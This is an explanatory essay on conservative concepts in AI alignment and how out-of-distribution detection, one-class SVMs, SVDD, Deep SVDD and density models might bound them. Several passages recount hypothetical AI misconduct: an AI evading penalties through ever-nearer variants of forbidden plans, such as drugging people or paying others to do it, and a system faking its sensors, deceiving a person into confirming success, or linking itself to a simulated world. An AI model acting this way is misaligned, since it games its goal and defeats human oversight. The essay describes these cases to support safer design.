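# Out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition as a technical basis for conservative concepts

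## What a conservative concept must accept and reject

A conservative concept is a category, learned from examples, whose boundary covers those examples, stays reasonably simple and accepts as little else as possible. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and it matters most for machines that produce things. A program that sorts photographs can use a loose concept of a screwdriver, because almost every object it sorts is either an ordinary screwdriver or plainly something else. A machine that makes screwdrivers selects the design itself, and it may select one that nobody had in mind when collecting the examples.

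Researchers in mainstream machine learning have worked for years on the related problem of getting a system to detect that an input is unlike its training data, and then to refuse it or pass it to a person. Their methods go by names such as one-class classification, novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Few of these methods were designed to produce a conservative concept, but they might still supply its boundary.

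### The pull toward the edge

An optimizer is a procedure that searches many options for the one that scores highest on some criterion. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how this can go wrong. When the criterion depends on only k of n variables, the optimizer will often set the others to extreme values, because the criterion doesn't constrain them and an extreme setting may slightly improve the score. If people care about one of those other variables, they may hate the result.

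A learned category can have the same defect. The Arbital wiki article *Conservative concept boundary* discusses a very early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. By default, the AI would learn the simplest rule that separates the smiling faces in its training set from everything else in the set. Molecule-sized smiley faces may also satisfy that rule, and the AI could make far more of them than of smiling people from the same amount of matter.

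Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* uses an invented story to show what can happen when programmers forbid bad cases as they spot them. They give an AI the goal of human happiness, and for a while it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. With more computing power, it works out that it could administer heroin. The programmers penalize heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it plans research into a new one. They widen the ban to any psychoactive drug that the AI administers by force. It then plans to build a separate machine to administer the drug, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use.

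Each new plan differs from the last by roughly the smallest change that gets past the latest penalty. In symbols, preferences U<sub>i</sub> have their optimum at X<sub>i</sub>, and the programmers add a penalty P<sub>i</sub> to exclude it. When the AI next gains options, the optimum of the amended preferences is some X<sub>i+1</sub> that closely resembles X<sub>i</sub> but is just outside the scope of P<sub>i</sub>.

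Arbital limits this prediction to systems that search, so that another option takes the blocked one's place. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list every relevant neighbour of the blocked option, and the system must lack a full account of what people value in that domain. In tic-tac-toe, one can check every square and be sure that none of them works almost like the centre, so a ban on the centre holds. In chemistry, no one can make such a complete check. Although "poisonous" is a single word, the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, and a handful of labelled examples will not be enough to define it.

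The evidence here is mostly argument, apart from one anecdote about a real case. A comment on the forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that generated strategies for a naval wargame and several times found a close neighbour of a strategy that a rule change had blocked. A commenter on Arbital's page objects that reasonable people won't build a system to maximize something minus a list of bad ways of getting it, because the design looks doomed from the start. The commenter may be right, but this doesn't show that such a system, if built, would avoid finding neighbours of the blocked strategies. Arbital concludes that a system should work inside categories of things that people have actively approved, which again raises the question of how to draw such a category.

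### Between the simplest rule and the smallest

Arbital introduces the trade-off with a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. Four rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | What it accepts beyond the four examples |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, −1 and 9<sup>999</sup> among them |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
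| Prime numbers between 3 and 19 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Nothing |

"All odd numbers" is the simple rule and the bare list is the merely memorized one. The two rules in the middle are conservative to different degrees. Nothing in the data favours any of the four. The rejected numbers are all even, so they give no reason to exclude −1, or 9. The choice has to come from a preference that the builder brings along, and one way to write that preference is to pick, among the rules C that fit the answers, the one with the lowest value of

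complexity(C) + λ · size(C)

where λ says how much the builder dislikes a large category. At λ = 0 the rule is "all odd numbers". A very large λ gives the bare list. "Size" is easy to count for whole numbers below twenty. For images or physical objects it depends on how one describes them and on what one counts as a unit of volume, so a good deal of the difficulty hides in that word.

A conservative concept can also reject too much. If the person was thinking of odd numbers up to 19, the prime-number rule wrongly rejects 9 and 15.

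In the same article's second example, an AI is shown five burritos and five things that are not burritos, and must then make a sixth burrito. The sixth cannot match any of the five molecule for molecule, so the AI could not make anything that the memorized rule accepts. The simple rule might accept a burrito containing botulinum toxin, because none of the five negative examples contained any and so the rule did not have to exclude poison. If a burrito with botulinum toxin were added to the negatives, the AI might still not learn to avoid ricin, and if one with ricin were added too, it might not learn to avoid radioactive iodine-131. The hope expressed on Arbital is that a narrow rule around five wholesome burritos would exclude all of these, including poisons that nobody thought of, because the accepted examples contained none.

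Taylor and colleagues describe a machine that learns the concept "screwdriver" from scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. They want it to make a fairly average screwdriver, but a careless design would produce extremely tiny ones because these are cheaper and easier to make. The simplest concept is unsuitable because it may contain many such edge cases. The smallest concept is too strict, since it contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The machine cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver at all.

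They find problems with each of the obvious techniques. One could train a classifier on both piles of objects and ask for the object that it most confidently labels a screwdriver. But the negatives that matter during such a search are edge cases, and the training set contains hardly any. Adding edge cases with correct labels helps only partly, because people find weird objects hard to judge and the retrained model still has other weak points. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour, would also learn a simple separation by default. A third technique trains a generator of objects against a critic that tries to tell them from real ones, and this can be too strict. If a machine lacks the exact shades of paint in the training examples, a critic that can detect the difference will reject everything it makes.

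Taylor and colleagues expect anomaly detection, the flagging of things that deviate from a defined normal, to usefully extend many of the other techniques. One approach they propose is to reduce each example to its important features, generate new objects that share those features, and use anomaly detection to catch strange objects that happen to match. They also suggest defining the concept as the set of things that are unambiguously positive, which connects it to learners that answer only when all remaining hypotheses agree. They are unsure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts are a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists apart from people's intuitions about it. There may therefore be no single correct boundary for an algorithm to find.

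A reader of Arbital's article asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. Another comment there expressed this as a formula that penalizes false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives and adds a term rewarding simplicity. The reply in the discussion was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and that the special difficulty is training data with ambiguities nobody knows about. That seems right, because a false-positive rate is measured only on negatives that somebody collected. If nobody collected a burrito with ricin in it, the rate is the same whether or not the rule accepts such burritos, so a heavier penalty on false positives gives the classifier no reason to reject them.

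### What machine learning offers

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), is the standard guide to the vocabulary. An input is in-distribution (an "insider") if it comes from the process that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD, an "outsider") if it does not. One-class classification learns a boundary around one category from its members alone. Novelty detection flags inputs that look unlike the training data, often by estimating how probable they are. Open-set recognition sorts inputs into several known categories and rejects inputs that belong to none of them. For classification, OOD detection is nearly the same task, tested on different benchmarks. Yang and colleagues find that a few techniques recur across these tasks: reading a classifier's outputs, estimating density, measuring distance to known examples, and checking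 how well a model can reconstruct the input.

Uncertainty estimates are another way to set a concept's boundary. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the data themselves. A blurred photograph that could show either a sailboat or a motorboat is an example of aleatoric uncertainty. A kind of vessel that was absent from the training data should raise epistemic uncertainty, so the boundary needs to be based on epistemic uncertainty.

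Out-of-distribution inputs can differ from the training data through covariate shift or semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Its example is a model trained on images of dogs sitting in front of grass and then given an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Semantic shift is a change in what kind of thing the input is, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is given a fox.

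The distinction between semantic and covariate shift matters more for conservative concepts than the surveys suggest. Mainstream OOD detection looks for semantic shift, and practitioners usually want a model to keep working under covariate shift. On most benchmarks, a detector should accept a screwdriver three millimetres long, because it is still a screwdriver. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical images and other high-risk uses, where a model should be "very conservative" and reject anything that deviates from the training distribution. A conservative concept is closer to these exceptions, but it cannot reject every deviation, because a concept learned from five burritos must still accept a sixth.

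Recent work on images has moved the definition of an outsider further from the accepted examples. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, describe how models such as CLIP, which match pictures to text, have made the older fields harder to tell apart. With CLIP, an outsider is an image that fits none of the class names a user supplies. If a builder types "screwdriver", the concept covers everything the word does, including tiny screwdrivers, and the accepted examples may not be used at all.

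Researchers also grade outsiders by how closely they resemble the training data, from near OOD (very similar) to far OOD (plainly different). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a benchmark that sorts unknown categories into "Easy" and "Hard" sets by how similar in meaning they are to the known ones. Miyai and colleagues warn that a common test, which uses the ImageNet photo collection as insiders and other collections as outsiders, may be easy because their content differs so much. They also report that one-class methods already reach around 99% on common image sets, which has contributed to reduced interest in the problem. A builder should give far-OOD results little weight, because an optimizer looking for the cheapest acceptable screwdriver will find near outsiders.

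### One score, one threshold, two errors

Almost all of these methods end by computing a number u(x) that measures how unfamiliar the input x looks, and rejecting x if u(x) exceeds a threshold t. The acceptance region is the set of all inputs with u(x) ≤ t. Many papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means x looks familiar. In *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024), for instance, the detector accepts x when its score reaches a threshold chosen so that 95% of insiders pass.

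A detector of this kind can make a false acceptance, which accepts something that does not belong, or a false rejection, which rejects something that does. False acceptance is the dangerous error for a conservative concept, while false rejection makes the concept less useful. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, as in this invented test with 1,000 insiders and 1,000 outsiders.

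| Threshold | Insiders accepted | Insiders rejected (false rejections) | Outsiders accepted (false acceptances) | Outsiders rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 950 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Strict | 600 | 400 | 50 | 950 |

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. Most OOD papers treat insiders as the positive class. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) defines its counts this way, and the threshold rule of ODIN, an early detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), follows the same convention. FPR95 is then the share of outsiders accepted when 95% of insiders are accepted. In the loose row, this is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

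Some safety papers reverse the roles. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) want to catch harmful requests to a language model, so they treat those requests as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of safe requests that the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. In the strict row, that is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Both figures are correct for the same detector, but the reversed one measures false rejections. Whatever its value, the share of harmful inputs that get through is fixed at 5%. Becktor and colleagues found studies that cite one another and switch between the two conventions without saying so, so a reader has to check which class each paper counts as positive. A figure near 95% means the detector has learned nothing useful, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes for its own balanced comparison, because random scores that let in 95% of one group also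 let in 95% of the other.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random outsider gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random insider, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike the area under the precision-recall curve, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists beside it, AUROC is the same whichever class is called positive. Its weakness is that it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. If straight lines connect the two settings in the table and the two extremes (accept nothing, accept everything), the invented detector has an AUROC of about 0.91, which seems high for a detector that accepts one outsider in five at its loose setting.

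For a conservative concept, it makes more sense to fix the false-acceptance rate first and then measure how many in-distribution inputs are still accepted. Yang and colleagues mention an open-set measure that does this, CCR@FPRx, which is the share of each known class that the system still recognizes at a chosen false-positive rate x.

### Writing the specification

Before fitting a boundary, a builder has to write down what the category is for, starting with the variations it allows, because the algorithms can't determine this. In Yang and colleagues' example of a "not-hotdog" detector, the builder decides to count French and American hotdogs alike, to treat steak and cats as anomalies, and to assume that nobody will submit a sketch. The accepted examples should then vary in every way that the category allows, but have no incidental features that reveal the category. Taylor and colleagues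 recount a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared its microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier sorted the bugs with remarkable accuracy by using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which changed with the day.

The harm an error does depends on who bears it. When a boundary is used to vet designs proposed by a machine, a false rejection may only mean that the machine has to propose another, so the builder can tolerate a great many. But when the boundary is used to decide who can use a service, each false rejection turns a person away.

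The specification should also state whether inputs arise naturally or are selected by a search. An error rate measured on a test set applies to inputs that arise in roughly the same way as the test inputs. An adversary, or an optimizer searching among accepted inputs, targets the errors and may find one that serves its objective even if the acceptance region has a 1% error rate on the test set. Arbital acknowledges that even a simple and conservative concept might include dangerous instances under enough optimization pressure.

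The last entry is the hardest to fill in. A boundary can enclose sensor readings or the things that cause them. Two burritos may produce the same photograph when only one of them is poisonous, so on Arbital's account the boundary should enclose burritos in the world, as the system models them, rather than pictures of them. Taylor and colleagues avoid this difficulty in the screwdriver example by assuming detailed 3D scans, but they address it elsewhere in the agenda with a system that must put a sandwich in a room. A camera, a scale and a person at a button are there to confirm it. The readings would all match those for a real sandwich if there were instead a printed picture of one in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale, and a person whom the system had tricked into pressing the button. Better sensors make the trick harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding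 them will keep up with a very capable system.

Their tentative alternative starts from a state G in which a sandwich is certainly present, because a person put it there. The system learns a compact description φ of the state of the world and rates any state S by how close φ(S) is to φ(G). If φ has to predict later observations well, it will distinguish A from B, since moving the camera would expose the print. State C is harder to rule out. There the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a simulated world that matches A in every future observation, so φ may not distinguish C from A. Requiring φ to change only slowly over time might help. Just before the switch, the system could still have looked and found no sandwich, so a slowly changing φ would keep C close to that earlier state and away from A. Taylor and colleagues say the approach still needs to be formalized and tested.

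Most detectors in the machine-learning literature score images, text, or features that a network computes from them, so these detectors are on the sensor side. A builder who uses one can still choose measurements that are hard to fake and write down what those measurements leave out. The finished specification for the screwdriver machine might look like this, with invented figures.

| Entry | Screwdriver machine |
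|---|---|
| Allowed variations | Shaft of 60 to 200 mm; flat or cross tip; any handle colour |
| Outside the category | Any other size; any metal or plastic absent from the accepted examples |
| Undecided cases | Go to a person before manufacture |
| False acceptance | At most 1 in 10,000, measured on near outsiders such as miniatures, chisels and awls |
| False rejection | Up to 30%, because the machine can propose another design |
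| Source of inputs | A search that favours low cost and can query the score, so tests must include such a search |
| What the boundary encloses | The finished tool: its measured dimensions, an assay of its metal and a torque test |
| What the measurements miss | Wear over years of use; toxic residue on the handle |

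## Fitting a boundary from accepted examples alone

Once a builder has a specification, they have to turn the accepted examples into a region. The basic idea of one-class classification is to find the smallest region that contains most of them.

### The smallest region that holds a given share

Suppose that a process P produces the accepted examples, and that the builder wants the region to hold a share α of what P produces, say 99%. The minimum-volume region is the set G that solves

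minimize volume(G) subject to P(G) ≥ α

where P(G) is the probability that a new item from the process lands in G. The way to hold 99% of the items in little space is to keep the places where they are dense and give up the places where they are sparse. The solution is therefore usually the set of all points where the density of P exceeds some level.

This comes close to the definition of a conservative concept. The constraint makes the region cover the examples, and the objective makes it accept as little else as possible. But the formula has no term for simplicity, and a finite sample needs one. Otherwise, a region consisting of only the training points would satisfy the formula, since it contains all of them and has zero volume. This is the memorized list from the guessing game. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) therefore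 looks for a "simple" region and requires that a new item fall outside it with a probability of at most ν (nu), which corresponds to 1 − α.

Volume is a poorer match for what the builder cares about. It counts all space equally, which amounts to assuming that outsiders are spread evenly, but a search for cheap screwdrivers finds outsiders in particular places. The formula also excludes the rarest 1% of accepted items, although people approved those as fully as the rest.

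### Spheres, planes and ν

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin (2004) set out in *Support Vector Data Description*, draws the smallest sphere around most of the examples. It chooses a centre c, a radius R and an allowance ξ<sub>i</sub> for each of the n examples:

minimize R² + (1/νn) Σ ξ<sub>i</sub> subject to ‖φ(x<sub>i</sub>) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ<sub>i</sub> and ξ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0

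The allowance is the amount by which an example's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², so it is zero for every example inside the sphere. The function φ turns an item into a list of features. If φ leaves the item unchanged, the region is an ordinary ball, which fits few real categories.

A kernel gives the region a more flexible shape. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which measures similarity and is 1 for identical items and falls toward 0 as they move apart. It corresponds to a φ that maps items into a very high-dimensional space, but the algorithm uses only the similarities and never computes φ. A sphere in that space corresponds to a curved region in the original space, possibly in several pieces.

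The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) of Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues uses a plane in place of the sphere. It places the plane as far from the origin as it can while keeping most of the examples on the far side:

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξ<sub>i</sub> subject to ⟨w, φ(x<sub>i</sub>)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξ<sub>i</sub> and ξ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0

Here w is the direction of the plane and ρ its offset. With a Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent, as Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep One-Class Classification*. Every φ(x) then has length 1, so all items lie on the surface of one large sphere, and a plane can cut off the same cap of that surface as a smaller sphere can. Either way, the finished rule accepts x if

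Σ γ<sub>i</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, x) ≥ ρ

This is a weighted average of the similarities between x and the accepted examples. Only the support vectors, the examples on or outside the boundary, have weights γ<sub>i</sub> above zero.

The parameter ν limits how many training items the region may leave out. With 10,000 accepted items and ν = 0.01, νn = 100, and each unit of excess distance adds a penalty of 1/100. If 60 items lie outside the sphere, reducing R² by one small unit adds 60 × 1/100 = 0.6 in penalties, which is less than the reduction of 1, so the sphere shrinks. Once 100 items lie outside, the added penalties equal any further reduction in R². At most 100 training items can therefore fall outside, and at least 100 must lie on or outside the boundary. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) reports that the share of items outside and the share on or outside the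 boundary both converge to ν as the sample grows.

The guarantee covers only the training items. It doesn't limit false acceptances, and the boundary may reject new members of the category much more often than it rejected training items. The number of support vectors divided by the sample size is a better guide to false rejections. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) describes this estimate, which works because removing an example that is not a support vector leaves the boundary unchanged, so the region would have accepted that example even without training on it. If 2,500 of the 10,000 items are support vectors, the boundary may reject up to about a quarter of new members, even though it rejected no more than 100 training items.

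### How kernel width moves the boundary

The width σ determines how far the influence of each example reaches. In an invented case, the only feature is shaft length, there are two accepted screwdrivers, of 80 mm and 160 mm, and ν is small enough that neither may fall outside. By symmetry each has a weight of ½, and the acceptance rule gives these regions:

| Width σ | Lengths accepted |
|---|---|
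| 10 mm | 80 mm and 160 mm, with almost no tolerance |
| 30 mm | 80 to 86 mm, and 154 to 160 mm |
| 40 mm | Everything from 80 to 160 mm |

The narrowest kernel memorizes the examples, and the widest fills the gap between them. All three widths satisfy the ν guarantee, since neither training item is outside the region, so ν doesn't help choose among them. Filling the gap seems harmless when the feature is length, but if the two groups were flat tips and cross tips, it might admit a tip halfway between the two, which fits no screw. With larger data sets and very wide kernels, the region approaches an ordinary ball and includes any empty space among the examples.

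Without negative examples, a builder has nothing to tune the width against. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, instead generate artificial outliers scattered uniformly around the accepted examples. The fraction that fall inside the region estimates its volume, and the builder can look for settings that keep this fraction low without rejecting many real examples. The approach suits data with only a few measurements per example. In ten dimensions, a ball that touches every side of a cube fills only 0.25% of it, and in a hundred dimensions practically no random point would land inside the ball. Distances between points also become more alike as dimensions increase, as the next section explains.

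Juszczak, Tax and Duin found in *Feature scaling in support vector data description* that the method is sensitive to how the builder scales each feature, so the choice of units matters too. With σ = 40, a difference of 80 millimetres has a large effect, but the same difference expressed in metres is 0.08 and has almost none.

### Deep SVDD and its collapse

A kernel on raw pixels works badly for photographs, because two pictures of the same object may differ at nearly every pixel. Kernel methods also compare every training item with every other, which for 10,000 items means 100 million similarities. Ruff and colleagues replaced the fixed φ with a neural network and trained it to pull the accepted examples together. Their method, Deep SVDD, has this as its simpler objective:

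minimize (1/n) Σ ‖φ(x<sub>i</sub>; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W<sup>ℓ</sup>‖²

W denotes the network's weights, W<sup>ℓ</sup> the weights in layer ℓ, and c a fixed centre. The first term is the average squared distance of the accepted examples from c, and the second, weight decay, keeps the weights small. A new item's unfamiliarity score is its squared distance from c. A second version of the objective has an explicit radius and keeps the ν guarantee.

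Both versions have a useless solution, in which the network maps every possible input to c. The distances are then all zero and training looks like a complete success, but a chisel or a cat also maps to c, so the acceptance region is the whole input space. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that it can happen in three ways. If training can move the centre, the network's weights can all become zero, which makes its output constant, and the centre can move to that output. If the network has bias terms, which are constants that a unit adds whatever its input, the output can stop depending on the input and the biases can place it at any centre. If the units have a bounded activation function, such as one that levels off at 1, a large weight can hold a unit at its bound for every training input, and the unit then acts as a bias.

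Their remedies follow from the proofs. The centre is the mean output of the untrained network over some of the examples. It stays fixed during training and must differ from the output of a network with all weights at zero. The network has no bias terms, and its activation functions are unbounded or bounded only by zero. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that Deep SVDD and a later version that also learns from some labelled data collapse when the architecture breaks such constraints.

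Even a network that meets these conditions loses the kernel methods' link between a small sphere and a small set of inputs. Deep SVDD shrinks a sphere in the network's output space, but its objective has no term for the volume of inputs that map into that sphere, so a small sphere can correspond to an enormous set of inputs. Total collapse is the extreme case, and a builder could notice it by feeding the network a few random pictures. A partial collapse, in which the network ignores one property of the input but responds to the rest, would be much harder to notice.

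*Needle in a Haystack* (2026) uses the method to find rare malignant cells. The researchers started from a pretrained network and used only patches from slides without disease. The bone-marrow experiments had just 9,185 such patches, so they averaged the scores of several networks trained from different random seeds. They rely partly on weight decay to discourage trivial solutions, although in the 2018 analysis the protection comes from the centre and the architecture.

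### What the benchmarks measured

Ruff and colleagues tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained on one category at a time and used the other nine as outsiders. Averaging their AUROC figures over the ten categories gives:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM / SVDD | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| Kernel density estimate | 86.9% | 64.9% |
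| Deep SVDD, simpler objective | 94.8% | 64.8% |

The network helped with digits, but on photographs its average was no better than the older methods'. The researchers gave the one-class SVM a small advantage by tuning its kernel width on a tenth of the test items. Deep SVDD scored 50.8% on birds, close to chance, and 75.9% on ships, its best category.

The kernel density estimate did best on trucks, deer and frogs. Ruff and colleagues suggest this is because most truck pictures divide horizontally into street and sky, and the deer and frog pictures share overall colours. A region fitted to trucks may therefore consist largely of street scenes. This is the same problem as the bubbles in the microscope slides, but it is harder to catch with one-class training because there are no negative examples photographed on the same street.

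Those figures are now dated, but they still serve as a baseline. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares nine methods on CIFAR-10 and ranks its own first, 9.62 points of AUROC ahead of the second. Its method reaches 78.55% on cats and 86.00% on trucks. The one-class SVM comes third, ahead of Deep SVDD, whose figures for cats, dogs and trucks match those of 2018 exactly and were probably copied. SVDD comes last, with 49.93% on trucks against 74.28% for the one-class SVM. These two methods are equivalent when they use the same Gaussian kernel, so the gap must come from the kernel, the settings or the preparation of the data. It is larger than most of the gaps between methods.

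The scores of around 99% that Miyai and colleagues report for one-class methods are probably due in large part to pretrained features. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (Saei and Arashloo, 2026) describes one such method, PANDA, which adapts a network pretrained on ImageNet and does well as long as it does not overfit to the accepted class. ImageNet contains labelled dogs, trucks and ships, so the network could tell these apart before it saw any accepted example. That training did not help it tell a wholesome burrito from a poisoned one. The tests also use outsiders from entirely different categories rather than near outsiders.

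Kernel methods can outperform deep ones on tables of measurements. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* found that Deep SVDD and two other deep methods performed inadequately on three tabular data sets. A kernel method is the sensible first choice for the screwdriver machine, whose data are measured dimensions and a metal assay. It also lets the builder see which accepted examples support any part of the boundary. For photographs, the builder needs a network, preferably a pretrained one, but should then ask what the network could have learned about the dangerous cases during pretraining.

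### Adding a few known negatives

SVDD can tighten its boundary with negative examples, and Saei and Arashloo's method builds on a version that puts a gap between the two groups. For a sphere of radius r and a margin ρ, it requires

squared distance ≤ r² − ρ² for accepted examples, and ≥ r² + ρ² for negatives

with penalties for violations. Training alternates between fitting this boundary to the network's current features and adjusting the network to reduce the violations. (The method also has a parameter called ν, but there it sets the weight of the margin and does not limit the share of outliers.) Saei and Arashloo report consistent improvements over their baseline. In their tests, however, each category's training negatives come from the same remaining categories as the outsiders in the test, so the gains say little about kinds of outsider that nobody collected.

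*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) shows that the benefit of a few labelled negatives can vary widely with the data set and the method. It tests eighteen methods with what appear to be ten labelled anomalies per data set as negatives. The methods' AUROCs range from 0.431 to 1.000 on the data set "cover", but only from 0.470 to 0.700 on "fault", where even the best method was weak.

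In a kernel method, a negative example removes an area about as wide as the kernel from the accepted region. Training on a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative therefore excludes one with ricin only if the chosen features place the two close together. A network may also learn whatever separates the accepted examples from these particular negatives, which would move the boundary back toward the simple classifier that conservative concepts were meant to replace. Known negatives are worth adding when they lie close to the concept and the specification already names them as outsiders, as with miniatures and awls. The builder should hold out some entire kinds of negative to test whether the boundary rejects a kind it was not fitted to. A later section on classifiers covers outlier exposure, which trains on many unrelated outsiders.

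### A contaminated set of examples

The accepted examples may include some that should have been rejected. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 are bad. At ν = 0.01 the region can leave out at most 100 training items, so at least 100 of the bad ones stay inside. A builder who suspects 2% contamination should set ν to at least 0.02 and expect the region to exclude some good items too.

The simplest check is to look at the accepted examples with the highest scores. When Ruff and colleagues ranked pictures of stop signs this way, the highest-scoring pictures showed deliberately altered signs and genuine signs seen from odd angles and badly cropped. A second check is to refit at several values of ν. If the radius drops sharply when ν rises from 0.005 to 0.01, a few distant examples had been stretching the region.

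Both checks find only contaminants that are rare and strange. Fifty nearly identical faulty screwdrivers form a dense patch, so the method will score them as familiar. A person has to look at examples from every cluster to find them, including the ones with low scores.

Cleaning can also remove too much. Tamang and colleagues give the example of removing illegible characters from a handwriting collection, even though people write some characters unclearly more often than others. A region fitted to the cleaned set would reject ordinary handwriting.

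### Dangers that no accepted example displayed

Whether a narrow boundary around the five wholesome burritos excludes poison depends on the features and their scale. Suppose the boundary uses a Gaussian kernel of width σ, and one feature is the amount of a toxin, which is zero in every accepted example. If a new burrito contains an amount t but is otherwise ordinary, its similarity to each accepted example is multiplied by exp(−t²/2σ²). At t = 3σ the factor is about 0.01, and almost any threshold will reject the burrito. At t = 0.1σ the factor is 0.995, and the burrito will probably pass.

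If the features are masses in grams, a width of 10 grams may suit the beans and the rice. Adding a milligram of botulinum toxin, far more than a lethal dose, then lowers the score by about five parts in a billion. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its spread among the accepted examples, but the toxin's spread is zero, so the data provide no scale for it.

Other routine steps can remove the feature. Before fitting their kernel baselines, Ruff and colleagues compressed the data with principal component analysis, keeping enough components to retain 95% of the variance. This step discards any quantity that never varies, so the region will then accept any amount of toxin. In a network, an input that is always zero produces no gradient for the weights attached to it, so training never strengthens the network's response to the toxin, and weight decay slowly weakens that response.

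The fitted region excludes a danger absent from the examples only if some feature detects it and the scale of that feature reflects the harm. The specification has to set that scale. A builder who doesn't know which poisons to fear could run a broad chemical assay and set a tolerance near zero for every substance absent from the accepted examples, much as the screwdriver specification excludes unfamiliar metals and plastics. But the region will then also reject a burrito with a new spice, because a new spice is as unfamiliar as a new poison when measured by these features.

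The builder can use a harmless variation to test how sensitive a boundary is. For example, the builder can remove every yellow-handled screwdriver from the accepted examples, refit the boundary, and submit the yellow-handled ones as new items. If the boundary accepts them, it would probably also accept items with a dangerous change that moves their features equally far.

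## Using a density model to judge what is typical

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a model of the density p(x) to the accepted examples and accepting a new item if its density exceeds a threshold. This is more direct than kernel methods, which look for the densest part of a category without estimating the density. The threshold is commonly set so that a chosen share of the distribution, such as 95%, falls inside the accepted region (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*). The unfamiliarity score is u(x) = −log p(x).

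For a long time nobody could estimate the density of photographs well enough to try this. Deep generative models, which learn to produce new images, changed that, because several kinds can also compute a density for any image. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the predictions together. A normalizing flow such as Glow uses an invertible network f to turn the image into a code f(x), and computes

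log p(x) = log p<sub>z</sub>(f(x)) + log |∂f/∂x|

Here p<sub>z</sub> is a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Training raises the density of the training images. Since the total probability must stay at 1, it seemed reasonable to expect that other kinds of images would get very low density.

### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

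Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed likelihoods for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They repeated the test with a model trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, using MNIST's handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images. The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log<sub>2</sub> p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

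| Training set | Its training images | New images from the same set | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The likelihoods of SVHN as a whole were shifted upward, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. Any threshold low enough to accept most CIFAR-10 images would also accept most SVHN images, and raising the threshold would remove CIFAR-10 images first.

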